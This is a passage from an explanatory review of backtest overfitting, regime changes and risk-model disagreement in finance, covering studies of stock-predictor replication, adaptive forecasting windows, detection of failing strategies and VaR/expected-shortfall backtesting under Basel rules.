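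Chen and Zimmermann deny that small stocks are the main reason for Hou, Xue and Zhang's high failure rate. They say that only about 26% of the strategies in that study had clearly significant results in the original papers. If a paper never showed that a portfolio was profitable, a weak result for that portfolio is not a failed replication. This objection matters more for judging the original research than for an investor who wants to know which portfolios make money.

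Results from other countries also depend on the method. Falck and colleagues applied their factors to eight foreign markets and found that the Sharpe ratio was on average 11% of its original US level. Those markets had fewer stocks, however, which left the portfolios with more random risk. One correction for this raised the figure to 41%, and another raised it to 73%.

Bayesian shrinkage estimates how far luck inflated the published results instead of sorting them into true and false. In Chen and Zimmermann's simplest version, a predictor's t-statistic t is the sum of a true value θ and random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The true values of all the ideas that researchers test follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The best estimate of the true value is then

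E[θ | t] = t × σ² / (1 + σ²)

Chen and Zimmermann estimate from the spread of published t-statistics that σ is about 3, so the multiplier is 0.9 and a published t-statistic of 3.0 shrinks to 2.7. If σ were 1, it would shrink to 1.5. The method resembles the James–Stein correction for the best of many backtests, but the correction is much smaller here because published t-statistics vary far more than they would from noise alone. Chen and Zimmermann calculate that the more elaborate models of Harvey, Liu and Zhu and of Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen both imply an average correction of about 13%.

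The simple model assumes that journals are equally likely to publish any result with a t-statistic above 2. If they prefer a t-statistic of 5 to one of 2.5, the published t-statistics will be more spread out than those of all the ideas tested. The extra spread would make the model overestimate the real differences between predictors, so its correction would be too small. The correction would also be too small if researchers tried several versions of each idea and reported only the best.

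Strategies generated mechanically provide a partial check, since journals did not select them. Chen and Zimmermann cite Yan and Zheng, who built 18,113 such strategies from company accounts. When every stock had the same weight, about 30% of the strategies had a t-statistic beyond 2 in either direction, compared with 5% expected by chance. Chordia, Goyal and Saretto focused on portfolios weighted by market value and found that only 10 to 20% passed that threshold. The results suggest that many simple stock predictors contain some real information, much of it in small companies.

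Chen and Zimmermann caution that this evidence may not apply elsewhere. Studies of stock predictors use widely available data and simple, standard methods, which leaves researchers fewer ways to overfit. In contrast, attempts to predict the return of the whole stock market in real time have replicated poorly. A bank that can adjust many details of a strategy before launching it probably has more freedom to overfit than a typical researcher studying stock predictors.

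### Overfitting, competition or a changed market?

Bailey and colleagues warned that when an overfit strategy fails, people would wrongly conclude that other traders had discovered the effect and traded it away. Their example used random prices, so there was no effect to discover. In real markets, all three explanations are possible, and they predict somewhat different patterns.

| Explanation | When performance should fall | What should fall most |
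|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | As soon as the backtest sample ends | Strategies chosen from many trials or short samples |
| Competition | After other traders learn of the strategy | Well-known strategies that are cheap to trade |
| Regime change | When the market changes, whatever the launch date | Strategies that depend on the same market conditions |

McLean and Pontiff found several signs of competition among investors that overfitting alone would not explain. After a predictor was published, trading volume rose in the stocks it selected, and short selling increased in the stocks it ranked worst relative to those it ranked best. Its returns also began to move more closely with those of other published predictors. Returns after publication were lower for predictors based on stocks that were cheap to trade.

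Falck and colleagues studied why some factors declined more than others and reached a different conclusion. Publication date explained 30% of the variation, and measures of overfitting explained another 15%. Measures of how easily traders could exploit a factor added almost nothing. Factors declined more if calculating them took more than two arithmetic operations, or if their original profits depended heavily on a few extreme observations.

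These percentages don't show how much of the average decline came from overfitting and how much from competition. If competition had reduced every factor's Sharpe ratio by 30%, it would explain none of the variation between factors. Liu therefore goes too far in saying that Falck and colleagues found overfitting responsible for most of the decline. The publication date could also reflect either overfitting or competition, because later researchers may have searched harder for results while hedge funds became quicker to copy them.

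The timing of the decline gives some support to competition as a cause. Falck and colleagues found that performance began to weaken about eighteen months before publication. They think this may be too fast for competition to explain, although they note that drafts were already circulating by then. In McLean and Pontiff's sample, the original data ended an average of 56 months before publication, so a decline due to overfitting should have started much earlier. McLean and Pontiff also found virtually no decline in the first year after the samples ended, though an estimate from a single year is noisy.

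Regime change is easier to rule out when it affects all strategies at once. McLean and Pontiff subtracted the average return of all predictors in each month and still found a 53% decline after publication. Liu compared each bank strategy with others of the same type. From the year before launch to the year after, the average strategy lost 1.3 percentage points relative to its peers, without rescaling for volatility. Regime change could explain that loss only if it hurt some strategies more than others of the same type.

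Liu also found larger declines among strategies launched after a strong year for their category. Performance improved by about 0.8 points for the 20% of strategies launched in the weakest conditions, but fell by roughly 3.5 to 4.5 points for the 40% launched in the strongest. This is partly automatic, because a strategy that has just had an unusually good year will show a decline even if its future return is average.

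Liu nevertheless turns the pattern into a rule that investors should subtract five points from a strategy's expected live return for every standard deviation its category was above average before launch. In Liu's example, investors should expect a strategy that earned 12% before launch to lose about 6%. The rule is too harsh. If conditions at launch are roughly normally distributed, the strongest and weakest fifths are about 2.8 standard deviations apart, so the observed gap implies less than two points per standard deviation. The gap also measures the fall in returns, not the live return the rule is supposed to predict.

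Crowding seems to have mattered less in Liu's data. The number of similar strategies launched in the same year had no detectable relationship with the average decline. However, Liu could not observe how much money investors put into each strategy, and one popular strategy may attract more money than ten unpopular ones.

The Quantopian study offers more direct evidence of overfitting because it measured how much developers backtested their algorithms. There is no obvious reason why competition or regime changes would hurt heavily tested algorithms more. But developers may have run more tests on weak ideas, so this relationship isn't proof of overfitting. Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez found that the most complex bank strategies lost over 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio than the simplest ones. This also points to overfitting, although complex strategies may depend more on particular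 market conditions.

A more informative study would record every version of a strategy before launch, then follow the chosen version and the rejected ones. If overfitting explains the decline, the chosen version should lose much of its lead as soon as the new data begins. A regime change should hurt similar versions together, and competition should reduce returns gradually as other traders adopt the same idea. Banks could run this study with their own records, including those of strategies they never launched.

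## Why can a sound backtest fail when the market regime changes?

Even with clean data and a complete record of trials, a strategy can be overfit to one market regime and still have a low PBO if the whole history comes from that regime. Bailey and colleagues note that CSCV, which recombines blocks of past returns, accounts for a structural break (a lasting change in how returns behave) only if the dataset includes the break.

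Methods that resample past data can't test a strategy against a regime absent from that data. Two markets could have identical prices over ten calm years, even if the calm then continues in one and ends in the other. CSCV, the Reality Check and purged cross-validation use only past data, so they would give the same result for both markets. Adding more splits or artificial histories doesn't help, because they reuse the same calm days. Simulating new prices from a statistical model doesn't help either if the analyst estimated the model on those ten years.

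### A strategy that works only in calm markets

Suppose a strategy earns 10% a year above the risk-free rate in calm markets, with a volatility of 8%. In turbulent markets it loses 20% a year, with a volatility of 25%. Over a period that contains both, the average return is the weighted average of the two returns, and the variance is very close to the weighted average of the two variances.

| Share of time in turbulence | Average return | Volatility | Sharpe ratio |
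|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% | 8.0% | 1.25 |
| 5% | 8.5% | 9.6% | 0.89 |
| 10% | 7.0% | 11.0% | 0.64 |
| 20% | 4.0% | 13.3% | 0.30 |
| 30% | 1.0% | 15.3% | 0.07 |

An analyst who tests this strategy once on ten calm years should find a Sharpe ratio of about 1.25, roughly four standard errors above zero. The best of 100 worthless strategies would have an average Sharpe ratio of only 0.80 over that period. The analyst hid no trials and used no future information, and the estimate is correct for calm markets. But if the market is then turbulent 30% of the time, the strategy will earn almost nothing.

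Samples with no turbulence can be common. If calm spells last 19 years on average and turbulent ones last one year, the market is turbulent 5% of the time. A randomly chosen ten-year period then has about a 56% chance of containing no turbulence, assuming that a spell's chance of ending doesn't depend on its age.

Even a break inside the dataset may not affect the PBO. Suppose the analyst divides the history into 16 blocks, one of them turbulent. The turbulent block is out-of-sample in half of the splits. There it makes up an eighth of the data and lowers the expected Sharpe ratio from 1.25 to 0.54. But if turbulence hurts all the trials about equally, their rankings hardly change, so the PBO hardly changes either.

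### Predictors that stopped working

Research on the equity premium, the stock market's return above the short-term interest rate, has long documented unstable relationships. Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, retested the best-known predictors, such as dividends relative to prices, on data up to 2005. In a walk-forward test, they compared each predictor's forecasts with the average premium up to the date of each forecast.

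Most of the predictors had performed poorly for about 30 years, and most were no longer significant even in-sample. Many had earlier been significant because of the years up to the 1973–1975 oil shock, and especially because of the shock itself. A backtest can therefore mislead when its data include an unusual regime, as well as when they lack one.

Critics objected that out-of-sample tests are less likely than in-sample tests to detect a real relationship. Welch and Goyal replied that this is true only if the relationship is stable, which an out-of-sample test is partly meant to check. They also found that the forecasts were poor late in the sample rather than early. A shortage of data should have hurt the early forecasts most, because they relied on the fewest observations.

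Newer predictors have done little better. *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) used data through 2021 to test 29 variables from more recent papers. More than a third were no longer significant in-sample, and half of the rest performed poorly out-of-sample. A few still worked reasonably well.

An earlier version, Welch, Goyal and Zafirov's *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, gives each predictor's coefficient in both halves of its sample. The sign changes in 19 of 54 regressions. The coefficient on a measure combining consumption, wealth and income went from 2.64 to −0.54. Investment relative to capital held up better, with coefficients of −2.17 and −0.93 and a positive out-of-sample R². However, a worthless predictor's coefficient would change sign about half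 the time, so a reversal doesn't show whether a real relationship ended or none ever existed.

### Hamilton's regime-switching model

If relationships differ between regimes, an analyst can try to model the regimes directly. The standard method is the regime-switching model that the economist James Hamilton introduced in 1989. A later survey by Hamilton illustrates it with an economy that moves into and out of recession. In a version with two regimes, the return on day t is

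return(t) = a(z) + b(z) × predictor(t) + noise with standard deviation σ(z)

The regime z is either 1 or 2 and can't be observed directly. Each day it switches with a fixed probability that depends only on the current regime. The analyst estimates the switching probabilities and both sets of coefficients together by finding the values that make the observed returns most likely.

The model updates the probability of each regime after every return. Suppose the strategy above has no predictor, and that each day a calm market has a 0.1% chance of turning turbulent and a turbulent one has a 2% chance of turning calm. The market is then turbulent 0.1/(0.1 + 2), or about 5%, of the time.

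A daily loss of 2% is about 550 times as likely in turbulence as in calm, so if the probability of turbulence is 0.1% one morning and the strategy loses 2% that day, the probability rises to 35%. A second 2% loss the next day raises it above 99%. A 2% gain on the first day, instead of a loss, would have raised the probability to 21%. The model detects turbulence mainly by the size of the moves, so it would be much slower to detect a regime in which average returns fell but volatility stayed the same.

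The analyst must choose the number of regimes, the variables that identify them, the length of the training window and the probability at which to stop trading. Testing every combination of three options for each of the first two, four window lengths and five probabilities takes 180 trials.

A rare regime also provides little data. If ten years of data include only six months of turbulence, the standard error of the estimated annual return in that regime is 35 percentage points, which is larger than the true 30-point difference between the regimes.

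### Labels that use the future

*Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026), a theoretical paper, calls financial markets a natural place to test such methods because regime changes are "observable and extensively documented". But much of that documentation comes after the change. Economists identify a recession months after it begins, and a regime-switching model fitted to the whole history uses later returns to label earlier days. A backtest that trades on those labels leaks future information, even if its return forecasts use only past data.

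Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann (2023) argued in *Pockets of Predictability* that US stock returns are predictable only in short periods, or pockets, separated by long unpredictable stretches. At each date, they compared a forecasting model's recent squared errors with those from using the historical average as the forecast, and identified a pocket when they expected the model to do better.

Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2024) replicated the study in a paper also titled *Pockets of Predictability* and found that the original code used data from both before and after each date. The code could therefore label a day as part of a pocket because the model's forecasts were about to be accurate. Cakici and colleagues concluded that correcting this error invalidated most of the study's findings.

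Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann (2024) acknowledged the error in *Comment on Cakici, Fieberg, Neumaier, Poddig, and Zaremba*. Their original rule produced many extra pockets when it used only past data, some lasting a single period, and the evidence weakened or disappeared. They then changed the method by shrinking the forecasts towards zero, simplifying the rule and ignoring pockets shorter than 21 trading days, and reported that their main conclusions held again.

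They made these changes after seeing the corrected results, so the new version adds trials on the same data. They report similar results with other amounts of shrinkage and other minimum lengths, but similar settings are likely to benefit from the same chance patterns in the data. Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2025) have since reported that predictability has declined considerably in recent decades and that potential profits depend heavily on trading costs.

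Even a model that labeled every known regime perfectly in real time would have no label for one that has never occurred. For example, a model with only a calm state and a turbulent state has to treat every new kind of market as a mixture of the two.

### How much old data should a model use?

An analyst could instead discard the data from before a break. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) showed that this is often a mistake if the aim is to minimise the average squared forecast error. Old data bias the forecast, but they also make it less noisy.

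A simple case shows the trade-off. Suppose a strategy's true Sharpe ratio changed by s, y years ago, and its volatility stayed the same. If a fraction f of the estimation window comes from before the change, the estimate is off by f × s on average. The window is y/(1 − f) years long, so the sampling variance is about (1 − f)/y. The expected squared error is therefore

f² × s² + (1 − f)/y

which is smallest when f = 1/(2s²y). If that value is 1 or more, the analyst should use all the old data available.

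If the Sharpe ratio changes by 1, the estimation window should include all the old data for the first six months. At six months, the estimate from the old data is wrong by 1, but an estimate from the new data alone has a standard error of 1.4. The share of old data in the window should fall to half after one year and a tenth after five years.

Pesaran and Timmermann find more generally that old data are most useful when the break was small or recent, or when volatility rose at the break. In the two-regime example, an estimate of the annual return from three months of turbulent data would have a standard error of 50 percentage points, whereas the calm average is wrong by 30.

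An investor may still prefer a shorter window, because old data always push the estimate upwards after a strategy has declined, and relying on that estimate will lead the investor to take too large a position. Squared error penalizes this overestimate no more than an underestimate of the same size.

The formula also requires the date and size of the break, which analysts can rarely estimate well, and it assumes that no new break occurs during the forecast period. Pesaran and Timmermann therefore suggest choosing the window that has recently produced the best forecasts, or averaging forecasts from several windows. They expect averaging to work better when breaks are small.

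Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, extended the analysis to the choice of model. They proved an upper bound on forecast error with three parts: how poorly the type of model can represent the true relationship, how much noise comes from estimating it on limited data, and how much the market has changed since the training period. A more complex model can represent the relationship better but needs more data to limit the noise, so it must use older data, which increases the error from market change.

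In their example, the link between a predictor and the return has a slope that drifts by η each period, plus a fixed curve of size γ. When each model uses its best window, the bound is about γ² + η^(1/2) for a linear model and η^(2/5) for a flexible one that can fit the curve. If η is 0.0001 and we ignore constant factors, the bounds are γ² + 0.010 and 0.025, so the linear model's bound is smaller unless γ is above about 0.12.

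Capponi and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, every estimation method loses accuracy when the market changes. If the current market may differ from the training data by a given amount, any method will have an error of about that size in some markets within that range, however well the analyst chose the model.

### Do adaptive models do better?

Capponi and colleagues tested a method that repeatedly chooses among linear models and random forests (averages of many decision trees) trained on different windows of past data. The method compares the models in pairs on past data and decides how far back to look for each pair. A longer period reduces noise, but the method penalises a period if its result differs from a shorter period's by more than noise would explain.

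They forecast the returns of 17 US industries from 1990 to 2016. The table gives the average out-of-sample R², measured against a forecast of zero.

| Method | 1990–2016 | 1990 recession | 2001 recession | 2007–2009 recession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive selection | 0.049 | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.041 |
| Selection on the last 32 months | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.096 | −0.001 |
| Selection on the last 128 months | 0.041 | −0.031 | 0.123 | 0.035 |
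| Selection on all history | 0.043 | −0.031 | 0.117 | 0.039 |
| Two-state regime switching | −0.026 | −0.441 | 0.081 | −0.008 |

The adaptive method did best in every column, although the 1990 column covers just five months. Its advantage over using all history was small. A portfolio based on it had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.33, compared with 0.30 for the best fixed window, a difference of about 0.10 in annual terms. Over 27 years, that difference would reach two standard errors only if the two portfolios' returns had a correlation of about 0.96 or more.

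The R² values may also be inflated for every method in the table, because Capponi and colleagues assigned some monthly factor values to every trading day of the month. Unless they lagged those values, forecasts early in a month would contain information from its end.

The regime-switching model's poor result is weaker evidence about regimes than it seems. With 129 predictors and two states, the model had 264 parameters to estimate, and by June 1990 there were only about 700 trading days of data. The other methods could choose linear models that shrink their coefficients to reduce noise, but the regime-switching model did not shrink its coefficients. Capponi and colleagues suggest that the short training period contributed to its failure in 1990, and they attribute its weak results overall mainly to its fixed linear form.

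The most recent data were not always the best guide in a crisis. Among the three fixed windows, the shortest did best in 1990 but the longest did best in 2007–2009. Capponi and colleagues point out that a long history may contain earlier crises that resemble the current one more closely than the calm months just before it do.

*Does Regime-Gated Attention Help Stock Return Prediction?* (Sarkar, 2026) tested a neural network that estimates the current market regime and uses it to adjust the weights of 11 groups of predictors. On Apple shares, the learned weights were almost exactly equal, and removing the regime component made no significant difference to the forecasts.

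This was partly due to a design flaw. The network multiplied two sets of weights that each summed to 1, which reduced the regime's influence by a factor of about 11. Fixing this made the regime component much stronger but didn't improve the forecasts.

Sarkar then tested several models on S&P 500 stocks, along with six methods that learned how to combine the models' forecasts. None of the six, including some that used the market regime, beat an equal-weighted average. Returns had so little predictable variation that the learned weights added more noise than information.

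Sarkar made every design choice on data from 2016 to 2022, registered the main hypotheses in advance, and tested the system once on data from 2023 to 2025. The main version, which forecast returns over 21 trading days, had a Sharpe ratio after costs of 0.59 in the first period and 0.08 in the second. The Sharpe ratio of a version with a five-day horizon fell less, from 0.39 to 0.34, but Sarkar had registered it only as a secondary test.

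Those Sharpe ratios can't establish that the market changed, because the standard error over three years is 0.58. The forecasts give stronger evidence. The average rank correlation between XGBoost's 21-day forecasts and later returns fell from 0.034 to −0.021, a drop of about 2.6 standard errors. But XGBoost was one of several models, so some of that drop may also be due to chance.

Other studies are more favourable to regime-aware models. *Tabular Deep Learning for Algorithmic Trading* (2026) cites a study by Pagliaro that reported economically meaningful results from a regime-aware model built from decision trees. The paper also warns that detecting regimes introduces its own errors.

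### How long does a failure take to show?

If a model can't adapt reliably, a manager can monitor the live results and stop trading when the strategy fails. Suppose the true Sharpe ratio falls by an amount d. The manager wants a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the fall. These requirements correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 standard errors, and the standard error after y years is about 1/√y, so the test needs

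y = (1.645 + 0.842)² / d² = 6.2 / d² years

| Fall in the true Sharpe ratio | Years of live results needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 |
| 1.0 | 6.2 |
| 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 2.0 | 1.5 |

Detecting that a strategy's true Sharpe ratio has fallen from 1 to 0 takes about six years of results if the manager knows when the decline began. If the strategy had five good years first and the manager tests its whole live record, the good years raise the average, and detection takes about nine and a half years from the start of the decline.

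Checking more often with the same 5% threshold would shorten the wait but cause more false alarms. A sequential test avoids the extra false alarms by updating the relative likelihood of the two Sharpe ratios after each return and stopping once the evidence is strong enough. With the same error rates, it would take just under four years on average to reach a decision if the strategy had already failed when monitoring began.

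When the strategy in the two-regime example enters the turbulent regime, its Sharpe ratio falls from 1.25 to −0.8. Detecting that drop from average returns would take about a year and a half. But the strategy's volatility also triples. If returns are normally distributed, a volatility test using five trading days of data has an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand.

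A strategy can keep working when volatility rises. In Sarkar's data for 2016 to 2022, a rule that bought stocks after a bad week forecast best when the market was volatile, so a manager who stopped trading whenever volatility rose would have missed its best periods. But the relationship didn't hold in 2023 to 2025, so a manager would have had little reason then to expect a benefit from increasing positions in volatile markets.

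## How far do risk models disagree in a crisis?

Banks use risk models to estimate how large a loss to prepare for, and the common models can give very different answers when a calm market turns turbulent. Danielsson and colleagues measured this disagreement with the risk ratio, which is the highest risk forecast divided by the lowest. If the models were equally good estimates of one true level of risk, the ratio should stay close to 1, apart from small estimation errors. At a ratio of 3, a bank could cut its reported risk by two-thirds by switching from the model with the highest forecast to the one with the lowest.

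*Blame the models* (Danielsson, 2008) had already shown that the most widely used models produce very inconsistent VaR forecasts. The risk ratio made it possible to track this disagreement from day to day.

### Six models, one history

Danielsson and colleagues chose the six models they considered most common in practice. Each model uses data from the last 1,000 trading days, about four years.

| Model | How it produces a 99% VaR |
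|---|---|
| Historical simulation | Takes the tenth-worst of the 1,000 returns |
| Moving average | Estimates volatility with equal weight on every day, then assumes a normal distribution |
| Exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) | Does the same, but gives each day 6% less weight than the day after it |
| Normal GARCH | Resembles EWMA, but estimates the weights from the data and pulls volatility back towards a long-run level |
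| Student-t GARCH | Uses the same volatility equation with a distribution that allows more extreme days |
| Extreme value theory | Fits a curve to the largest losses only and reads the VaR off the curve |

The three models that assume a normal distribution multiply their volatility estimate by 2.33, because a normal variable falls more than 2.33 standard deviations below its average only 1% of the time. They differ in how they estimate volatility. EWMA and GARCH update the variance (the square of volatility) after every return:

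EWMA: variance(t+1) = 0.94 × variance(t) + 0.06 × return(t)²

GARCH: variance(t+1) = ω + α × return(t)² + β × variance(t)

With four degrees of freedom, a fairly fat-tailed case, the Student-t version raises the multiplier from 2.33 to 2.65, which adds 14% to the VaR at the same volatility.

Extreme value theory works without a volatility estimate. If a share s of days had losses larger than a threshold u, the 99% VaR is u × (s / 1%)^(1/ι), where ι is the tail index, which is lower when extreme losses are more common. For example, if 5% of days lost more than 2% and the tail index is 3, the VaR is 2% × 5^(1/3), or 3.4%. The expected shortfall is the VaR times ι/(ι − 1), or 5.1%.

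Suppose a market has had 1,000 days of 1% volatility and then falls by 5% a day for five days. In the EWMA model, the old variance of 1 keeps a weight of 0.94⁵, or 0.734, and the new squared returns of 25 get the remaining 0.266. The variance rises to 7.4, the volatility to 2.7% and the VaR to 6.3%. In the moving average, the five days make up only five of the 1,000 observations, so the variance rises to 1.12 and the VaR to 2.5%.

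| Point in time | EWMA | Moving average | Historical simulation | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1,000 calm days | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 1.0 |
| After five losses of 5% | 6.3% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 2.6 |
| After ten losses of 5% | 8.1% | 2.6% | 5.0% | 3.1 |
| After 60 more calm days | 2.6% | 2.6% | 5.0% | 1.9 |

The historical simulation estimate barely changes until the tenth large loss, when it jumps to 5%. It stays there until one of those losses drops out of the window, almost four years later. The losses' effect on the EWMA estimate fades long before then.

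The ratio therefore responds more to changes in volatility than to its level. If volatility stayed at 5% for 1,000 days, all three models would again give about 11.6%. If 60 calm days then followed, EWMA would fall to 2.9% while the moving average was still at 11.3%, a ratio of 3.9.

### The record from 1974 to 2012

Danielsson and colleagues used daily returns from January 1970 to December 2012. Their sample contains 439 US banks, insurers, property companies and trading firms, each among the 100 largest financial companies at the start of at least one year. They also studied the S&P 500 and several portfolios. They used the first 1,000 days for estimation, so the forecasts begin in 1974.

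The table gives the highest ratio during each episode. The columns marked ES use 97.5% expected shortfall estimated from overlapping ten-day returns, which the Basel Committee proposed in 2013.

| Episode | S&P 500, VaR | S&P 500, ES | 100 largest financial companies, VaR | 100 largest financial companies, ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 crash | 2.64 | 4.23 | 3.20 | 4.67 |
| 1980 recession | 2.05 | 5.42 | 2.36 | 12.32 |
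| 1981–82 recession | 2.23 | 7.40 | 2.46 | 17.68 |
| 1987 crash | 9.52 | 11.84 | 9.76 | 62.81 |
| 1990–91 recession | 2.06 | 9.80 | 2.50 | 27.02 |
| 1998 collapse of the hedge fund LTCM | 4.73 | 4.94 | 3.53 | 5.38 |
| 2001 recession | 2.02 | 5.08 | 2.45 | 3.99 |
| 2007–09 recession | 6.74 | 9.46 | 7.07 | 8.48 |
| Average, all days | 1.76 | 2.63 | 1.88 | 2.73 |

Ordinary recessions hardly increase the disagreement among VaR models. The S&P 500 ratio peaked at about 2 in 1980, 1990 and 2001, not far above its long-run average of 1.76. The models disagreed more when markets fell suddenly, as in 1987, 1998 and 2008.

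Individual companies had higher ratios, averaging 2.26 over all stocks and days. The median company's ratio peaked at 7.62, and the highest for any company was 71.43. Some of these extremes probably reflect failed estimations that a bank would have noticed. Danielsson and colleagues report that Student-t GARCH estimation sometimes found no solution, or produced tails so fat that they pushed up the VaR.

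To check that no single model was responsible for the disagreement, Danielsson and colleagues recalculated the S&P 500 ratios without each model in turn. They describe the results as almost unchanged, which is true of the average (1.64 to 1.76) but not of every peak. Without Student-t GARCH, the 2008 peak falls from 6.74 to 4.44 and the 1998 peak from 4.73 to 2.96. Removing a model can lower a peak only if that model gave the highest or lowest forecast that day. This implies that the extreme forecasts came from Student-t GARCH and the moving average in 2008, but from normal GARCH and historical simulation in 1987. No single model causes the disagreement in every crisis, although the size of a peak can depend heavily on one model.

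Danielsson and colleagues say that the proposed ES rules triple model risk on average, but this describes the peaks better than the typical day. Across the seven assets and portfolios they report in detail, the full-sample average ratio rose by 20% to 50%. Most of the increase came from the overlapping returns. For the S&P 500, switching to ES alone raised the average ratio from 1.76 to 1.84, whereas using overlapping returns with VaR raised it to 2.40. A single crash day enters ten successive ten-day returns, so it can produce all ten worst observations in a sample of 1,000. Historical simulation would then base its entire 99% VaR on that one day.

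Risk models also disagree on measures of systemic risk, which build on VaR. One of them, marginal expected shortfall, is a company's average loss on the market's worst days. Its ratios were generally closer to 1 because Danielsson and colleagues defined those days as the worst 5%, which are easier to estimate than the worst 1%. Another, CoVaR, is the VaR of the whole financial system when one institution is in distress. Its ratios were higher on average than those for VaR.

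### Does market uncertainty cause the disagreement?

Danielsson and colleagues compared the S&P 500 risk ratio with the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility derived from option prices. The correlation was 19.2%, so a straight-line relationship explains less than 4% of the variation, although they call the two highly correlated. A weak correlation makes sense if the ratio responds mainly to changes in volatility.

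Danielsson and colleagues also used a Granger causality test to check whether past values of the VIX help to forecast the risk ratio beyond what the ratio's own past values can. The VIX did help, but the ratio did not help to forecast the VIX. On this basis, they described model risk in their 2014 abstract as "increasing with and caused by market uncertainty". In the abstract of the published 2016 article, they claim only that it increases with market uncertainty.

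The weaker claim fits the evidence better. A crash can raise the VIX at once and affect the models' estimates over the following days. The VIX would then predict the ratio even if expected volatility had no effect of its own.

Danielsson and colleagues also compared each crisis with the twelve months before it. They built 1,000 portfolios with random weights on the 100 largest financial companies and averaged each portfolio's risk ratio over the two periods. The ratio was higher during the crisis in seven of the eight episodes, all except the 1990 recession. The difference was statistically significant in 1987, 1998 and 2008.

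The random portfolios show that these results don't depend on a particular choice of weights. But all 1,000 portfolios went through the same eight episodes, so they provide little evidence about the next crisis. If the ratio were equally likely to rise or fall each time, it would rise in at least seven of eight independent episodes about 3.5% of the time. This is reasonable evidence of a general tendency, though the sample is small.

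### What a VaR backtest can detect

Danielsson and colleagues argue that a VaR backtest may not settle which of two disagreeing models is better, because a model can do well on one criterion, such as the number of exceptions, and badly on another, such as their clustering. Most VaR backtests also assume that exceptions are independent and equally likely every day, which is false when a market moves from calm to turmoil. In a VoxEU column, Danielsson and colleagues describe an analyst whose two models both passed their VaR backtests but put the risk of the same portfolio at $1 and $10.

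The Basel test counts exceptions over 250 days. If losses exceed the VaR with probability p each day, independently of other days, the number of exceptions follows a binomial distribution. The last three columns below follow from the probabilities in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. The second column shows how far the reported VaR is below the correct one if returns are normal.

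| Days with losses above the VaR | VaR too low by | Green zone | Amber zone | Red zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate) | 0% | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 12% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 19% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 25% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 29% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A bank that understates its VaR by a fifth all year will usually leave the green zone, but it has less than a one-in-four chance of reaching the red zone. The limits for single trading desks are looser. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision makes a desk stop using its own model to calculate capital only after more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. A desk whose losses exceed its 99% VaR on 5% of days will still have 12 or fewer exceptions at that level in about 52% of years.

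The test is much better at catching large errors that persist. *Why risk is so hard to measure* (Danielsson and Zhou, 2017) estimated an average tail index of 3.3 for US stocks. With such tails, a VaR at half its correct level would produce exceptions on about 10% of days, or 25 a year, which is far into the red zone. Two models whose estimates differed tenfold for a whole year could not both pass.

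If a model is accurate for 230 days and then forecasts half the true risk during the first 20 days of a crisis, it would have an expected 4.3 exceptions and would stay in the green zone about 57% of the time. VaR backtests are therefore worst at detecting the brief failures that produce the highest risk ratios.

When the Basel Committee designed the test, it acknowledged in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) that no threshold could catch all the bad models without also penalising many good ones. It also warned that a major regime shift could produce many exceptions in a short time even for an accurate model, because past volatilities and correlations would no longer apply. Supervisors could then require only that the bank update its model quickly. The committee wanted them to make this allowance only under the most extraordinary circumstances, since any bank in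 the red zone would have an incentive to blame the market.

### How much data does one model need?

Even a bank that knew which model was right would have to estimate it from limited data. Danielsson and Zhou split the daily returns of US stocks from 1926 to 2014 into samples of different lengths and estimated the VaR and ES of each by historical simulation. They then resampled blocks of days within each sample to see how much the estimates varied. The ranges below contain 99% of the new estimates, as multiples of the original estimate.

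| Days in the sample | 99% VaR | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.65–1.49 | 0.63–1.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.74–1.35 | 0.69–1.35 |
| 5,000 | 0.84–1.20 | 0.80–1.24 |

For independent returns, Danielsson and Zhou show that the standard error of the VaR, as a share of its true value, is about 1/(ι√k), where ι is the tail index and k is the expected number of days with losses beyond the VaR. A sample of 1,000 days has only ten such days, so with a tail index of 3.3 the formula gives a standard error of 9.6%. The resampled stock data gave 13%, probably in part because turbulent days cluster.

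A sample of 5,000 days gives a more precise estimate, but it covers 20 years and probably mixes several regimes. Pesaran and Timmermann studied this trade-off for return forecasts. It is worse for the bank because only one day in a hundred provides much information about the 99% VaR.

Danielsson and Zhou also argue that ES is harder to estimate than VaR. By their formula, the variance of the error is 41% larger for a 97.5% ES than for a 99% VaR when the tail index is 3.3. The stock data support this less strongly. With both measures at the 99% level, the standard errors over 1,000 days were 14% for ES and 13% for VaR, and over 300 days ES was more precise.

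They mistakenly conclude that a bank whose returns have a tail index of 4 could report a VaR about 5% too low and keep the 89.2% chance of a green backtest result that an accurate model has. If losses are independent, the chance of a green result, which means at most four exceptions, depends only on how often losses exceed the reported VaR. Lowering the VaR makes exceptions more frequent, so it always reduces that chance. The error comes from treating the fifth-largest loss of the year as normally distributed, which is a poor approximation.

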